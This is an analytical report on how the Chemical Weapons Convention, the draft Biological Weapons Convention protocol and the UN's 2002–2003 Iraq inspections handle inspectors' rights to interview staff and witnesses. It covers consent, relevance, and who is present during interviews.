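# Interview rights in Chemical Weapons Convention inspections and the draft Biological Weapons Convention protocol

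## The two treaties and their inspections

Most of the world's states have given up chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The CWC entered into force in 1997 and has a standing body of international inspectors, who may enter sites, interview the people who work there, read records and obtain samples. The BWC has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that would have provided for them. The draft included interview clauses, but it never became law. The CWC and the draft protocol show how diplomats have tried to write down a right to question people, which anyone drafting inspections of AI research would also have to do.

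Both bans depend on what a material is for. Members of the CWC undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the definition of such a weapon is very wide. It covers any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of both ballpoint ink and mustard gas, so finding a drum of it proves little until someone explains its intended use. The BWC likewise bans microbes and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification.

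Only the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, largely because of when the two treaties were written. States signed the BWC on 10 April 1972, when the Soviet Union still refused foreign inspectors on its soil, and the drafters left verification out. Biological weapons were also harder to verify, since a laboratory can grow a stock from a single vial. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) sets out two options for a state that suspects a breach of the BWC. The state can seek consultations, which are voluntary, or complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members hold vetoes. Russia complained to the Council about American biosecurity programmes in Ukraine, without success.

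The BWC committed its members to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. By the time those talks ended in 1992, Moscow had accepted on-site inspection, and the Chemical Weapons Convention included the verification system that the BWC still lacks. A BWC working group is now discussing verification again ahead of the 2027 review conference.

### How the chemical rules fit together

The CWC consists of 24 articles and three annexes (on chemicals, on verification and on confidential information), and the annexes are as binding as the articles. The articles contain the basic obligations and set up the institutions. Article IX, for instance, gives a state the right to request an inspection of another state it suspects of cheating. The practical rules are in the Verification Annex, which has eleven parts, listed in the contents pages of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Part II contains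 general rules on matters ranging from visas to laboratory analysis. Parts III to V add special rules for declared weapons and the plants that made them, Parts VI to IX for the chemical industry, Part X for inspections requested on suspicion of cheating, and Part XI for investigations of chemical attacks.

Under paragraph 66 of Part II, the general rules apply to every inspection, but a special part prevails where it differs from them. The main interview right, in paragraph 46 of Part II, therefore extends to inspections of every kind. Part XI has its own provisions on questioning victims and eyewitnesses, which take precedence when the inspection concerns an attack.

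The OPCW, which implements the treaty, supplements it with facility agreements, made with states about particular sites, and an inspection manual of detailed procedures. Each team also carries an inspection mandate, the written instructions that set out what it must establish and what it may do. Under paragraph 39 of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a team must not do anything beyond that mandate.

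In this report, "host state" means the state whose site or territory the inspectors visit. The CWC's term for this is "inspected State Party", and the BWC draft's is "receiving State Party". In the CWC, "Host State" means only a state on whose territory another state's facility stands. A host representative is a person the host state chooses to accompany the inspectors.

### The organisation behind the inspectors

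The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has three main organs. All member states meet in the Conference of the States Parties. The Executive Council, which AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020) describes as the decision-making body, has 41 of the 193 members. The Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General, employs the inspectors. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November 2026 that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid.

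A host state may reject individual inspectors when the Secretariat proposes them or object to them later, in which case the objection takes effect after 30 days. It cannot remove anyone from the team once it has been notified of an inspection. After the visit, the inspectors have ten days to write a confidential, factual report, which also covers how well the host state cooperated. The host state may attach comments. If the facts suggest a breach, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council without delay. An employee's answer therefore normally reaches other governments, if at all, through the inspectors' report and the Director-General.

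### Three kinds of inspection, two of them unused

A routine inspection covers a site that the host state has declared, and involves no accusation. A challenge inspection begins when one state accuses another of a violation and names a site, declared or not. A team then arrives at short notice, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of all its members. In an investigation of alleged use, inspectors try to establish whether someone has used chemical weapons, and they may visit hospitals and bombed villages as well as chemical plants.

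No state has ever requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed this for 1997 to July 2025, and news coverage up to late November 2026 mentions no request since.

States have suspected violations without using the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection procedure. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accused Russia of killing the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin that falls under both treaties. They took the matter to the OPCW, which has investigators, while the biological treaty has none. But Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* noted that their letter did not appear to be a formal request under Article IX, whose inspection procedure had never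 been used. On 5 March the five states took the milder step of requesting clarification from Russia under paragraph 4 of that article. Russia replied on 13 March, and France followed up with a letter that the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) passed on to the Executive Council's members.

Russia has been similarly restrained in pursuing its own accusations. It alleges that Ukraine uses toxic chemicals, and Sputnik's *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况* (2026), a Russian state media report, says Russia asked the OPCW to send experts to Russia as technical assistance under Article VIII. This brings inspectors to the accuser's territory by invitation, so no state has to admit them at an adversary's request.

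Most of the OPCW's investigative work has taken a similar form. Over the past decade the Secretariat has sent ad hoc missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, usually with the consent of the government concerned. The OPCW says the drafters of the formal mechanisms had "a different security and political environment" in mind. A challenge inspection team might also be slow to enter a country. As of May 2025, 51 member states had not designated the points of entry where inspectors are to arrive, and 20 had given no usable information about visas.

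Inspectors have long questioned staff at declared plants, where the host state expects to pass inspection, and witnesses on missions that a government has agreed to. Outside exercises, they have never questioned employees at a site that the host state did not want them to see. Conclusions about the rules for that situation therefore have to rest on the treaty text and on argument.

### The draft protocol for biological weapons

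The Ad Hoc Group, a forum of BWC member states chaired in its later years by the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, met in Geneva from 1995 to negotiate an inspectorate for the treaty. Brugger's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* describes the scheme as of spring 2001. States would declare certain laboratories and production plants. Declared facilities would receive visits, some chosen at random to encourage accurate declarations and some to clear up doubts about a declaration or a missing one. A facility investigation, the counterpart of the CWC's challenge inspection, would examine a suspected site only if a majority of the protocol's own executive council voted for it, whereas a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the CWC's council votes to stop it. A field investigation would look into suspected use of biological weapons or a suspicious outbreak. If the requesting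 state alleged an attack on its own territory, the investigation would go ahead unless three-quarters of the council voted to stop it. The talks collapsed later in 2001, and the protocol never opened for signature.

The rolling text was the group's working draft of the protocol and the basis of negotiation from July 1997. Delegations put square brackets around anything they had not agreed on, from one word to a whole paragraph, and rival wordings often appeared side by side. The composite text, which Tóth issued on 30 March 2001, was a complete treaty without brackets, with 30 articles, three annexes and nine appendices. *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) compares the two versions article by article and shows how Tóth resolved the brackets. He mostly kept the text outside them, then kept some of the bracketed text and dropped the rest. For example, he kept one of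 the six bracketed paragraphs in the preamble. Delegations also disagreed about two species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and people, and he listed *Brucella suis* but dropped *Brucella abortus*.

Pearson and his co-authors supported the protocol and judged nearly all of these compromises fair. Several governments disagreed, and China, Cuba and Pakistan wanted the rolling text to remain the basis of the talks. Tóth acknowledged that his version could not replace it unless every delegation agreed. Clean wording in the composite text, including in its interview clauses, is therefore evidence of what Tóth thought states might accept, which is weaker than evidence that they had accepted it.

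### What an interview adds

The CWC's general rules allow inspectors to interview people, walk around and look, examine any records they think relevant, and have the host state's or the facility's staff take photographs. Local staff normally draw samples while the inspectors watch, and the team may analyse them on site or send them to at least two outside laboratories.

These methods are good at establishing what is in a building, reasonably good at establishing when it arrived, and much worse at establishing why it is there. Suppose inspectors find a corrosion-resistant reactor that is missing from the site plan. A swab from it shows a chlorinated residue, and an invoice gives the year of purchase. This evidence fits a pesticide line as well as a weapons precursor. A process engineer can tell them who ordered the vessel, what it made before the last refit and why nobody updated the plan.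 Both treaties define what they forbid partly by its purpose, so establishing purpose is one of an inspection's main tasks.

An engineer may lie to inspectors or repeat what a manager said to say, but inspectors can check the explanation against other evidence. If a reactor made pesticide for three years, there should be sales records, waste shipments and a second operator who remembers the work. Interviews are useful mainly because they help inspectors decide where to look next and give them more chances to find contradictions between a false story and the records. Answers that inspectors can't check are much less useful.

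Inspectors can also learn from people about things that are no longer there. In August 2025 experts from Syria's chemical weapons programme under Bashar al-Assad, whose government had fallen the previous December, shared information with the Secretariat. In January 2026, the OPCW (2026) reported, a team spent three days at a military base examining undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. Interviews can continue even when inspectors cannot travel. OPCW teams kept up interviews and document reviews while site visits in Syria were on hold, according to the transcript in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The new Syrian government wanted the old programme found, so the case shows only how much knowledgeable people can contribute when their government is content for them to talk.

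Inspectors need skill to question people well, but most trained as chemists, engineers or munitions specialists. The Secretariat's training programme for 2024 and 2025 included a course in investigative interviewing, with role-play, at the UN's Geneva office, along with courses on breathing apparatus and gas chromatography.

An interview differs from the briefing that opens every inspection. In the briefing, which lasts at most three hours, facility representatives use maps and explain the site, its activities, its safety rules and the practical arrangements. The site's management decides who speaks and what they present. In an interview, the inspectors choose whom to question and what to ask, within limits that the host state can invoke. Interviews also differ from requests for clarification under paragraph 51 of Part II. When something is ambiguous, the inspectors ask the host representative,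 who must clear it up during the inspection but may do so without the inspectors hearing from the employee who runs the machine.

An interview also differs from whistleblowing. A whistleblower chooses when and to whom to come forward, and usually hopes the employer will not find out. An employee in a CWC interview is questioned at an inspector's request, with the host state's representatives in the room. Part II provides no way for workers to approach the inspectors in private and no protection for those who try.

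## Who may be questioned, and whether they must consent

CWC inspectors have a "right to interview any facility personnel" under paragraph 46 of Part II, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces. Under the draft protocol for biological weapons, a team investigating a suspected site "may interview any relevant personnel of the facility with their explicit consent", according to paragraph 33 of the rules for facility investigations in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (2000). Interviews under both clauses are meant to establish relevant facts, and host representatives attend them. But the biological clause permits interviews rather than granting a right to them, covers only "relevant" personnel, and requires their consent, which the chemical clause does not.

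The biological wording dates from August 2000 and comes from a set of proposals for the chairman and the Friends of the Chair, the diplomats who steered particular chapters, so delegations had not yet agreed to it. The document strikes through words proposed for deletion, but the UN's scan has lost some of the strikethrough lines. The rolling text that the BWC Ad Hoc Group issued in February 2000 has the same sentence, with the consent phrase in square brackets. The August proposal most likely removed the brackets and kept the phrase. Tóth usually retained unbracketed wording when he wrote the composite text the following spring, so the consent requirement probably survived into that version.

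### A right or a permission

If inspectors have a right to interview staff, the host state has a duty to let them, and a government that sends the night shift home to keep it away from inspectors breaks the treaty. Wording that inspectors "may" interview staff permits the interviews but on its face creates no such duty, so what the host state must do remains open.

The draft says the team "may" question people, the same verb it uses for looking around buildings and examining equipment. This could simply be how diplomats write down powers, but the draft calls some of the team's other powers rights. On reaching the perimeter of a suspected site, the team has a right to start monitoring the exits and to go under escort to any other part of the perimeter. The host state also has a right to object to questions. A host state's lawyers would certainly point to the difference in wording.

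Paragraph 32 of the draft protocol places all on-site activities, including interviews, under the draft's access provisions. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* reports that under the composite text the team and the host state would negotiate access, but the host state would have "the right to make the final decision". If it gave less than full access, it would have to make every reasonable and feasible effort to demonstrate compliance in another way. A host state could therefore try to decline an interview with a microbiologist and offer the production logs instead.

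The CWC's paragraph 46 allows inspectors to request only necessary information, and obliges the host state to "furnish" it. The BWC draft's paragraph 33 keeps the limit on inspectors but omits the host state's duty. This omission probably matters more than the change from "right" to "may", because under the CWC the host state must still provide the information if an interviewee is evasive.

The two texts are closer on challenge inspections. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's analysis calls paragraph 46 a "limited right" and explains that paragraph 47 of Part X takes precedence in these inspections. The host state can then negotiate restrictions on interviews, sampling, photography and the inspection of documents, but it does not have the final say on them. Inspectors' right to interview is therefore strongest in routine inspections, where the host state usually has the least to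 hide.

### Any employee, or only relevant ones

Paragraph 46 lets inspectors choose to question "any facility personnel", such as the plant director, the shift operator, the storekeeper or the cleaner. It does restrict what they may ask, and the host state can object to a question as irrelevant, but only after an inspector has asked it.

The host state can object that a person is not relevant before any questions are asked, because the BWC draft's interview clause includes the word "relevant". The draft does not assign that decision to anyone, so both the inspection team and the host state could claim it. The CWC avoids this problem for documents, since paragraph 47 of Part II lets inspectors see the records "they deem relevant".

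The draft's procedure gives the host state a small advantage in that dispute. The host state's opening briefing has to cover the availability of personnel who may be relevant, so it has the first chance to suggest names. The team then writes a plan listing the personnel it wants to see, considers the host state's comments, and may revise the plan as the investigation goes on. The team can add people the host state left out, but it may have to argue for them.

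The narrower wording is reasonable in some respects. Investigators with 84 hours on site are unlikely to spend them interviewing canteen staff, and a pharmaceutical company would welcome the assurance that the team could not question its whole sales department. But the wording could be a problem for interviewing junior employees, who are easy to dismiss as irrelevant even though they have useful information. An animal-house attendant knows how many guinea pigs died last month, and a driver knows where the drums went. Such employees are useful partly because their managers may not have thought to prepare them.

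### Whether an employee has to answer

The CWC's interview clause, paragraph 46, does not mention consent, but it also places no duty on employees personally to answer and sets no penalty for staying silent. The host state has the duty to furnish information. The refusals that inspectors may record are those "to permit interviews or to allow questions to be answered", which are decisions by someone with authority over the employee.

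The US government reads it this way too. According to the analysis on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, representatives of a facility are "not absolutely required to answer questions", which preserves their Fifth Amendment protection against self-incrimination. The host state must still provide the necessary information. If it does not "require or allow" its personnel to answer, for whatever reason, the inspectors will almost certainly report this.

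The word "require" implies that a government might compel an answer, and nothing in paragraph 46 prevents it from doing so. An American chemist could therefore stay silent while a chemist in a country with weaker protections faced dismissal or prosecution for doing the same, and both inspections could comply with the CWC. The American analysis is one member's interpretation, written with the US Constitution in mind, and does not bind other governments.

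Paragraph 46 obliges the host state to supply information, but not to produce the person who knows the answer. The information could come from an official, another employee or a file. Inspectors who want to know why a plant bought a particular reactor may get a written explanation without being able to ask the engineer who ordered it a follow-up question.

Under the BWC draft, employees could refuse to be interviewed whatever their national law said. The word "explicit" suggests that turning up for an interview would not count as consent. The draft sets a higher standard for medical matters, requiring investigators to get "informed written consent" before examining a patient or reading medical records that might identify an individual. For an interview, spoken consent would apparently be enough, and the interview clause does not require anyone to tell employees how the team might use their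 answers.

Employees at a suspected weapons laboratory would have good reason to want this protection. Brugger notes that the composite text required members to pass laws prohibiting individuals from doing what the BWC bans. A technician who admitted to filling a spray tank with anthrax could be confessing to a crime in front of officials of the government that would prosecute it.

But the consent requirement would also suit a host state with something to hide. An employer could quietly tell its staff to decline interviews, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether a refusal was voluntary. The government could then truthfully say that it had permitted the interview. The CWC would still require it to give inspectors the necessary information, but the draft's interview clause contains no such duty. The draft's procedure for written questions does not clearly help either, because it begins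 when the host state objects to a question, not when an employee refuses an interview, so there could be nobody obliged to answer.

The consent requirement also limits what a cooperative government can do. Suppose a new government wants investigators to question a scientist from its predecessor's weapons programme. Under the CWC, it could order the scientist to answer if its own law allowed that. Under the BWC draft, the investigators could not interview an unwilling scientist, although the government could do its own questioning and pass on the answers.

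### Visits to declared facilities

Most meetings between biologists and the proposed inspectorate would have happened during visits, which involved no accusation. Brugger reports that the composite text capped visits at 120 a year, of which 50 to 75 per cent would be randomly selected transparency visits. A transparency visit would involve at most four people and require 14 days' notice. A clarification visit would require seven days' notice, and the executive council could impose one if a state did not offer it. For both kinds of visit, the host state could take measures to protect national security and commercial information.

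Brugger's summary does not list interviewing among the visitors' rights. This is weak evidence that they had no such right, because the summary also omits interviews in investigations, which the August 2000 draft covers in several paragraphs. The equipment a team could normally bring included voice recorders, so Tóth presumably expected visitors to hear explanations worth recording. The host state could decide whether to let them use the recorders.

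### Victims, witnesses and farmers

When someone alleges a chemical attack, paragraph 21 of Part XI (reproduced on the South African legislation site Acts Online) gives CWC inspectors the right to interview eyewitnesses, people the chemicals may have affected, medical personnel, and others who treated victims or came into contact with them. Inspectors may also examine victims, see their medical histories if available, and take part in autopsies where appropriate.

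The paragraph does not require consent, even for a physical examination, but it would be odd if a wounded villager had to submit to one. As with plant employees, the more natural reading is that the state may not keep inspectors away from the villager, who remains free under the CWC to refuse them.

The list in paragraph 21 centers on the victims. It does not expressly include the people who made the chemical, filled the shells or gave the order, though a member of a gun crew might count as an eyewitness. To question a chemist at a plant, investigators would have to rely on the general right in paragraph 46. A stubborn host state might dispute that they have this right, because the rules in Part XI prevail wherever they differ from the general ones, even if, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's analysis stresses, the two do not conflict. But paragraph 21 concerns different people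 from paragraph 46, so the sensible reading is that it adds to the general right rather than replacing it.

The BWC Ad Hoc Group's draft rules for field investigations cover more people, but investigators could interview them only with their consent. Eyewitnesses include anyone who "could provide information on a specific incident". Investigators could also interview people who may have been exposed, and those responsible for exposed animals or plants, about the effects of the exposure. A further paragraph covers "other individuals", with government officials and the staff of medical, veterinary, pharmaceutical and agricultural institutions as examples. The draft introduces these examples with "such as", so the list is not exhaustive.

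Investigators would need to interview such a wide range of people because the release of a microbe may go unseen, symptoms may take days to appear, and the first sign of an attack on livestock may be an entry in a vet's records. The area under investigation could also cover up to 1,500 square kilometres for human disease and 15,000 for animal and plant disease. The interviewees would have more control over their interviews than employees at a suspected site, since they could ask host representatives to stay away and could themselves object to questions.

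Some witnesses would have left the area before the investigators arrived. If the team needs to interview such people to fulfil its mandate, paragraph 29 of the field rules lets it identify them to the host state. The host state "shall enable" the interviews, which is the firmest duty in the draft's interview clauses, but the interviewees must still consent.

This rule works best for patients. The team has to give the host state information about the disease's cause or spread that shows why it needs the interview. It can do that easily enough for someone who fell ill and went to a hospital in the capital, but much less easily for an official who may know who ordered a release. In August 2000, delegations had still not agreed whether to limit the rule to people "who are normally resident" in the investigation area. The bracketed words would have excluded a visiting scientist or a soldier on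 a short posting. The draft does not explain how a host state could enable an interview with someone who had gone abroad.

### Former staff, contractors and head office

A hypothetical factory presses castor beans for oil. The leftover mash contains ricin, a toxin that both treaties cover, and another government suspects the factory of purifying it for weapons. An operator runs the extraction line. The project leader who ordered an unexplained purification unit left two years ago and now lives in another city. A research director at the company's head office approved the purchase, and an outside contractor services the unit's filters twice a year.

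The table shows whom inspectors could question. The last column assumes that an alleged ricin attack in a nearby town has led to a field investigation, and that the people concerned could provide information about it.

| Person | CWC inspection of the factory | BWC facility investigation | BWC field investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Yes, if relevant and willing | Yes, if willing |
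| Contractor | Arguable | Arguable, and only if relevant and willing | Yes, if willing |
| Former project leader | No | No | If willing, but difficult outside the area |
| Head-office director | Probably not | Probably not | If willing, but difficult outside the area |

Who may be questioned at the factory depends on the meaning of "personnel", which neither interview clause defines. The word ordinarily means people who currently work somewhere, which rules out the former project leader. A contractor who came in every day and took orders from the shift manager would be fairly easy to include. One who comes twice a year would be harder to include, though inspectors would have a better argument if they arrived to find the contractor working on the filters.

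The BWC draft's definition of a facility, which delegations still disagreed about, leaves unclear whether the contractor and the research director count as facility personnel. It describes a facility as rooms, laboratories, buildings or other structures, which "may have an identifiable boundary and/or a single operational control". If the boundary decides, the contractor belongs to the facility while working inside it, and the research director does not. The research director has a stronger claim if operational control decides. A host state could choose whichever reading excluded the person it less wanted inspectors to question.

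CWC inspectors have two partial remedies. First, they can ask the host state why the factory bought the purification unit. The state's duty to furnish necessary information extends beyond what current employees remember, so the government may have to telephone the former project leader to find out. It might bring her to the site, but the inspectors cannot insist on hearing from her directly. Second, after the inspection, they meet the "personnel responsible for the inspection site" to review their preliminary findings and clear up ambiguities. That phrase could include the research director, but it gives the inspectors no right to summon anyone in particular.

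The BWC draft's rules for facility investigations cover evidence kept elsewhere only if it is on paper or in a computer. Under paragraph 45, the team could ask the host state to make specific documents from another location available at the facility, subject to the access provisions. The purchase file could therefore come from head office. No similar paragraph covers the director who signed it or the project leader who wrote the request.

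In a field investigation, the project leader's old job would not matter, because the test is whether she can provide information about the incident. The team could interview her if she was in the area and willing to talk. If she was at home in another city, paragraph 29 would apply, and the team would need to connect her to the cause or spread of the poisoning. Even with that connection, the team could not interview her there if delegations kept the words about normal residence.

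Suppose the field investigation then led investigators to suspect the factory where the former project leader had worked. Brugger reports that the composite text allowed a field investigation to become a facility investigation if a site was "directly relevant" to the concern, with the normal procedures for facility investigations then applying. If those procedures kept the August 2000 wording, investigators would lose their means of questioning the former project leader when the investigation changed type.

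## Who else is in the room

When inspectors question the operator of the castor-oil factory's extraction line, someone from the operator's government normally listens. The CWC's interview clause, paragraph 46 of Part II, provides for interviews "in the presence of representatives of the inspected State Party", and the operator has no right to ask them to leave. An employee who knew of a state weapons programme could therefore reveal it in the interview only in front of representatives of the government that ran it.

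### The host state's right to attend

Two other paragraphs of Part II, in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reinforce this rule. Under paragraph 41, host representatives accompany the inspectors as they work if the host state asks. Paragraph 49 gives the representatives "the right to observe all verification activities", which include interviews. An official could therefore still sit in under paragraph 49 even if drafters deleted the words about presence from paragraph 46. Private interviews would require an exception to all three paragraphs.

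The host state can choose not to use its rights under paragraphs 41 and 49. Paragraph 46 is worded more strictly, since it makes the presence of the state's representatives part of the inspectors' own right to interview staff. The rule exists for the government's benefit, so a willing government could surely let inspectors talk to a shift worker alone, but neither the inspectors nor the worker can insist on it.

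A less relaxed government might try to put off an interview by saying its representatives were busy at the other end of the plant. Inspectors would have good grounds to object under paragraph 41, which forbids the escorts from delaying or hindering the team.

Paragraph 46 contains few rules on how representatives should behave during an interview. The host state may object to irrelevant questions, so its representatives must be able to interrupt. The paragraph does not specify whether they may take notes, sit next to the employee or answer on the employee's behalf. If a representative answers for the employee, the inspectors get information that the host state must furnish anyway, but they do not hear from the employee.

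Paragraph 46 mentions only the host state's representatives, so a plant manager has no separate right to attend an interview. But the government can name the manager as one of its representatives. That could matter a good deal to an employee of a private company, who may worry more about a manager who decides on promotions than about a visiting official.

The interpreter may also come from the host state. Paragraph 26 requires the host state to provide or arrange any interpretation inspectors need for interviews, and the OPCW pays for it. An interpreter hired by the government could soften an awkward answer, and inspectors who do not speak the language might not notice.

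Even if everyone else left the room, the inspectors' notes might not stay private. Under paragraph 50, the host state can ask for copies of the information and data that the Secretariat gathers about its facilities. When an inspection ends, the team gives the host state its preliminary findings and copies of the written information and data it has gathered. A host state could plausibly argue that both rules cover interview notes, in which case a private interview would protect the operator for a few days at most.

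### Witnesses to a chemical attack

Interviews after an alleged chemical attack have a separate rule, paragraph 21 of Part XI (as published on Acts Online), which does not mention host representatives. The general rules in Part II probably rule out reading this omission as a right to private interviews.

Under paragraph 66, those rules apply except where a special part differs from them. Paragraph 21 does not say whether witnesses may speak in private, and that omission is a weak basis for claiming that it differs from those rules.

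Paragraph 49 is a better basis for filling the gap than paragraph 46, because it covers all verification activities, whoever takes part in them. Paragraph 46 requires representatives to attend interviews with "facility personnel", and a farmer who saw a shell land is not facility personnel. Paragraph 41 also lets officials travel with the team. The host state therefore probably has a right to send someone to observe the farmer's interview, but the interview does not need an official present to be valid.

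This difference gives inspectors some room to negotiate, because a person can observe an interview without hearing it. Inspectors at a hospital could propose that an official watch from the far end of the ward. That arrangement would be harder to reconcile with "in the presence of" in paragraph 46. Inspectors would have a particularly good case during a medical examination, which paragraph 21 also allows. Read literally, paragraph 49 would let an official watch a doctor examine a patient's burns, which few governments would want to defend in public.

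Inspectors can also meet witnesses in another country. The rights to accompany and observe belong to the state whose site or territory is under inspection. If a family has fled across a border, officials from their home government have no obvious right to attend an interview in the new country.

### The two rules in the biological draft

Under the BWC Ad Hoc Group's August 2000 draft protocol, host representatives attend every interview in a facility investigation, which examines a suspected site, and "may include a legal advisor and/or a senior member of the facility staff". In a field investigation, which examines a suspected attack or outbreak, they attend "unless the individual concerned indicates otherwise".

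The rule for facilities expressly allows an employee's boss to be in the room, whereas the CWC leaves this to the host state's choice of representatives. The rule also allows a lawyer for the host state, but nothing in the interview clause lets the employee bring one. The employee and the state could easily have opposing interests, since a government accused of making anthrax might find it convenient to claim that a technician had acted alone.

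A technician can decline an interview but cannot ask for a private one, so a technician with something to report must either say it in front of the employer or not say it at all.

In a field investigation, any witness whom the field rules let investigators interview can ask the representatives to leave and need not give a reason. Unless the witness objects, the representatives attend and, "if possible and appropriate", assist. Their help could be valuable, since a local vet or health official may know the dialect, the family and the way to the farm.

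The investigation team is also responsible for interpretation in these interviews, though the host state can supply it on request. This protects privacy better than the CWC's arrangement, because a witness who has sent the official out of the room gains little if the interpreter reports to the same ministry.

The draft does not explain why only field investigations give people this choice. Part of the reason is probably that witnesses in these investigations are often patients, who expect some privacy when they talk about their health. An employee at a suspected site may know about vaccine processes or military defences, and the host state cannot object to questions it does not hear. But this explanation is incomplete, because government officials and pharmaceutical staff interviewed in the field may know just as many secrets and can still ask the representatives to leave.

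Another reason may be that the host state is often not the suspect in a field investigation. A government that says a neighbour has attacked it wants its citizens to talk. Negotiators could have regarded private interviews in such cases as a courtesy to witnesses, whereas at a suspected site they would have seen them as a way to gather evidence against the host.

The choice would matter most when an outbreak appeared to come from the host state's own laboratories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Under the draft's field rules, a doctor who had treated the victims could have asked Soviet officials to leave before describing the patients' lungs.

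The two rules could also apply to the same person. If someone used ricin in a town near the castor-oil factory, investigators could interview the line operator as a witness, and the operator could ask for privacy. If suspicion then turned to the factory and the inquiry became a facility investigation under the August 2000 rules, the operator would lose that choice.

Even in field investigations, the draft protects what a witness says less well than it first appears. The host state receives the interim report within 30 days of the investigation's end, and the report's supporting evidence includes "records of interviews". The host state can also ask for copies of everything the team has recorded. The draft requires "the most stringent protection measures" for medical information, but its interview paragraphs contain nothing similar. Even if a witness sent the official out of the room, the official's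 ministry might read the conversation a month later.

Asking for privacy also draws attention to the person who asks. Because the representatives attend by default, a nurse who wants to speak privately has to tell an official to leave, and the official may well remember it. Making private interviews the default would be safer, and anyone who wanted a representative present could ask for one.

### Private interviews in Iraq

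The UN Security Council took the opposite approach in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, it required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors left in 1998 with many questions unresolved. The Council set the terms for their return in *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, which it adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered nuclear weapons.

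The UN Security Council demanded that Iraq give inspectors "private access to all officials and other persons" they wished to interview. The inspectors could choose where and how to hold interviews, inside or outside Iraq, and they alone could decide whether Iraqi observers attended. They could also help interviewees and their families travel abroad, because a scientist interviewed outside Iraq would not be free to talk if his or her children were still in Baghdad.

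Iraq accepted the resolution, but the scientists mostly refused the interviews. According to the IAEA (2003), by 28 January UNMOVIC had asked 13 people for private interviews, three of them twice. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) counts 28 people by the end of February. None of them agreed at first. At talks in Baghdad on 19 and 20 January, Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept, and three changed their minds shortly before the next round of talks in February.

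A UN spokesman told Reuters that those three interviews took place on 6 and 7 February without observers or recordings. Fox News' *Iraqi Scientist Interviewed Privately* reported that most of the other scientists wanted a recording, which the inspectors rejected because people would be less candid if their government could review what they had said. A recording can intimidate witnesses almost as much as an official can, but it may also protect them by letting them prove to a suspicious government that they revealed no secrets.

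Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Security Council on 7 March that 10 of 38 people had given interviews on UNMOVIC's terms, seven of them in the previous week. Iraq seemed to have encouraged them not to ask for observers or taping. According to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003), the inspectors had conducted 14 of the 54 private interviews they requested by the time they left on 18 March, the day before the American-led invasion began. These figures cover all of UNMOVIC's work, including missiles, so probably fewer than 14 of the interviews were about chemical and biological weapons.

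UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews* describes an interview of about four hours with a senior scientist and another of two and a half hours with a missile expert. No Iraqi witness was present at either.

The nuclear inspectors made more progress by accepting less privacy at first. The IAEA interviewed 17 people of its choosing, according to the report of the British Iraq Inquiry. Interviewees at first insisted on an Iraqi observer, and later agreed to be alone with the inspectors if the interview was taped. Only two interviews were eventually held with neither an observer nor a tape, but the agency still found most of the interviews a significant help in understanding Iraq's activities at the time.

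Blix also told reporters, in remarks carried by RFE/RL, that interviews with minders present were "not useless", but that Iraq was a totalitarian country where intimidation had happened before. The IAEA's experience suggests that such interviews work best when interviewees have information that their government wants to share. The agency found no evidence of a nuclear weapons programme, so its interviewees could give it such information. A minder's presence does not stop people from saying that a programme has ended, but it can make it difficult for them to say that one continues.

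The resolution imposed duties on Iraq but could not make a frightened person talk. UNMOVIC had sole discretion over who attended, but in practice each scientist could prevent a private interview by not turning up. Iraq's promise to "encourage" people was also hard to assess, because encouragement from Saddam Hussein's government could mean permission to speak freely or instructions to attend and repeat the official account.

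The government could influence interviews even when none of its officials were in the room. Blix said in March that it was difficult to prevent undue influence inside Iraq, and that UNMOVIC would soon ask to hold interviews abroad. The inspectors left eleven days later. In June he told the Security Council that they had had time to interview only a handful of the many people who, according to Iraq, had helped destroy its biological and chemical weapons in 1991. The United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) also reports his warning that the regime "continued to cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews".

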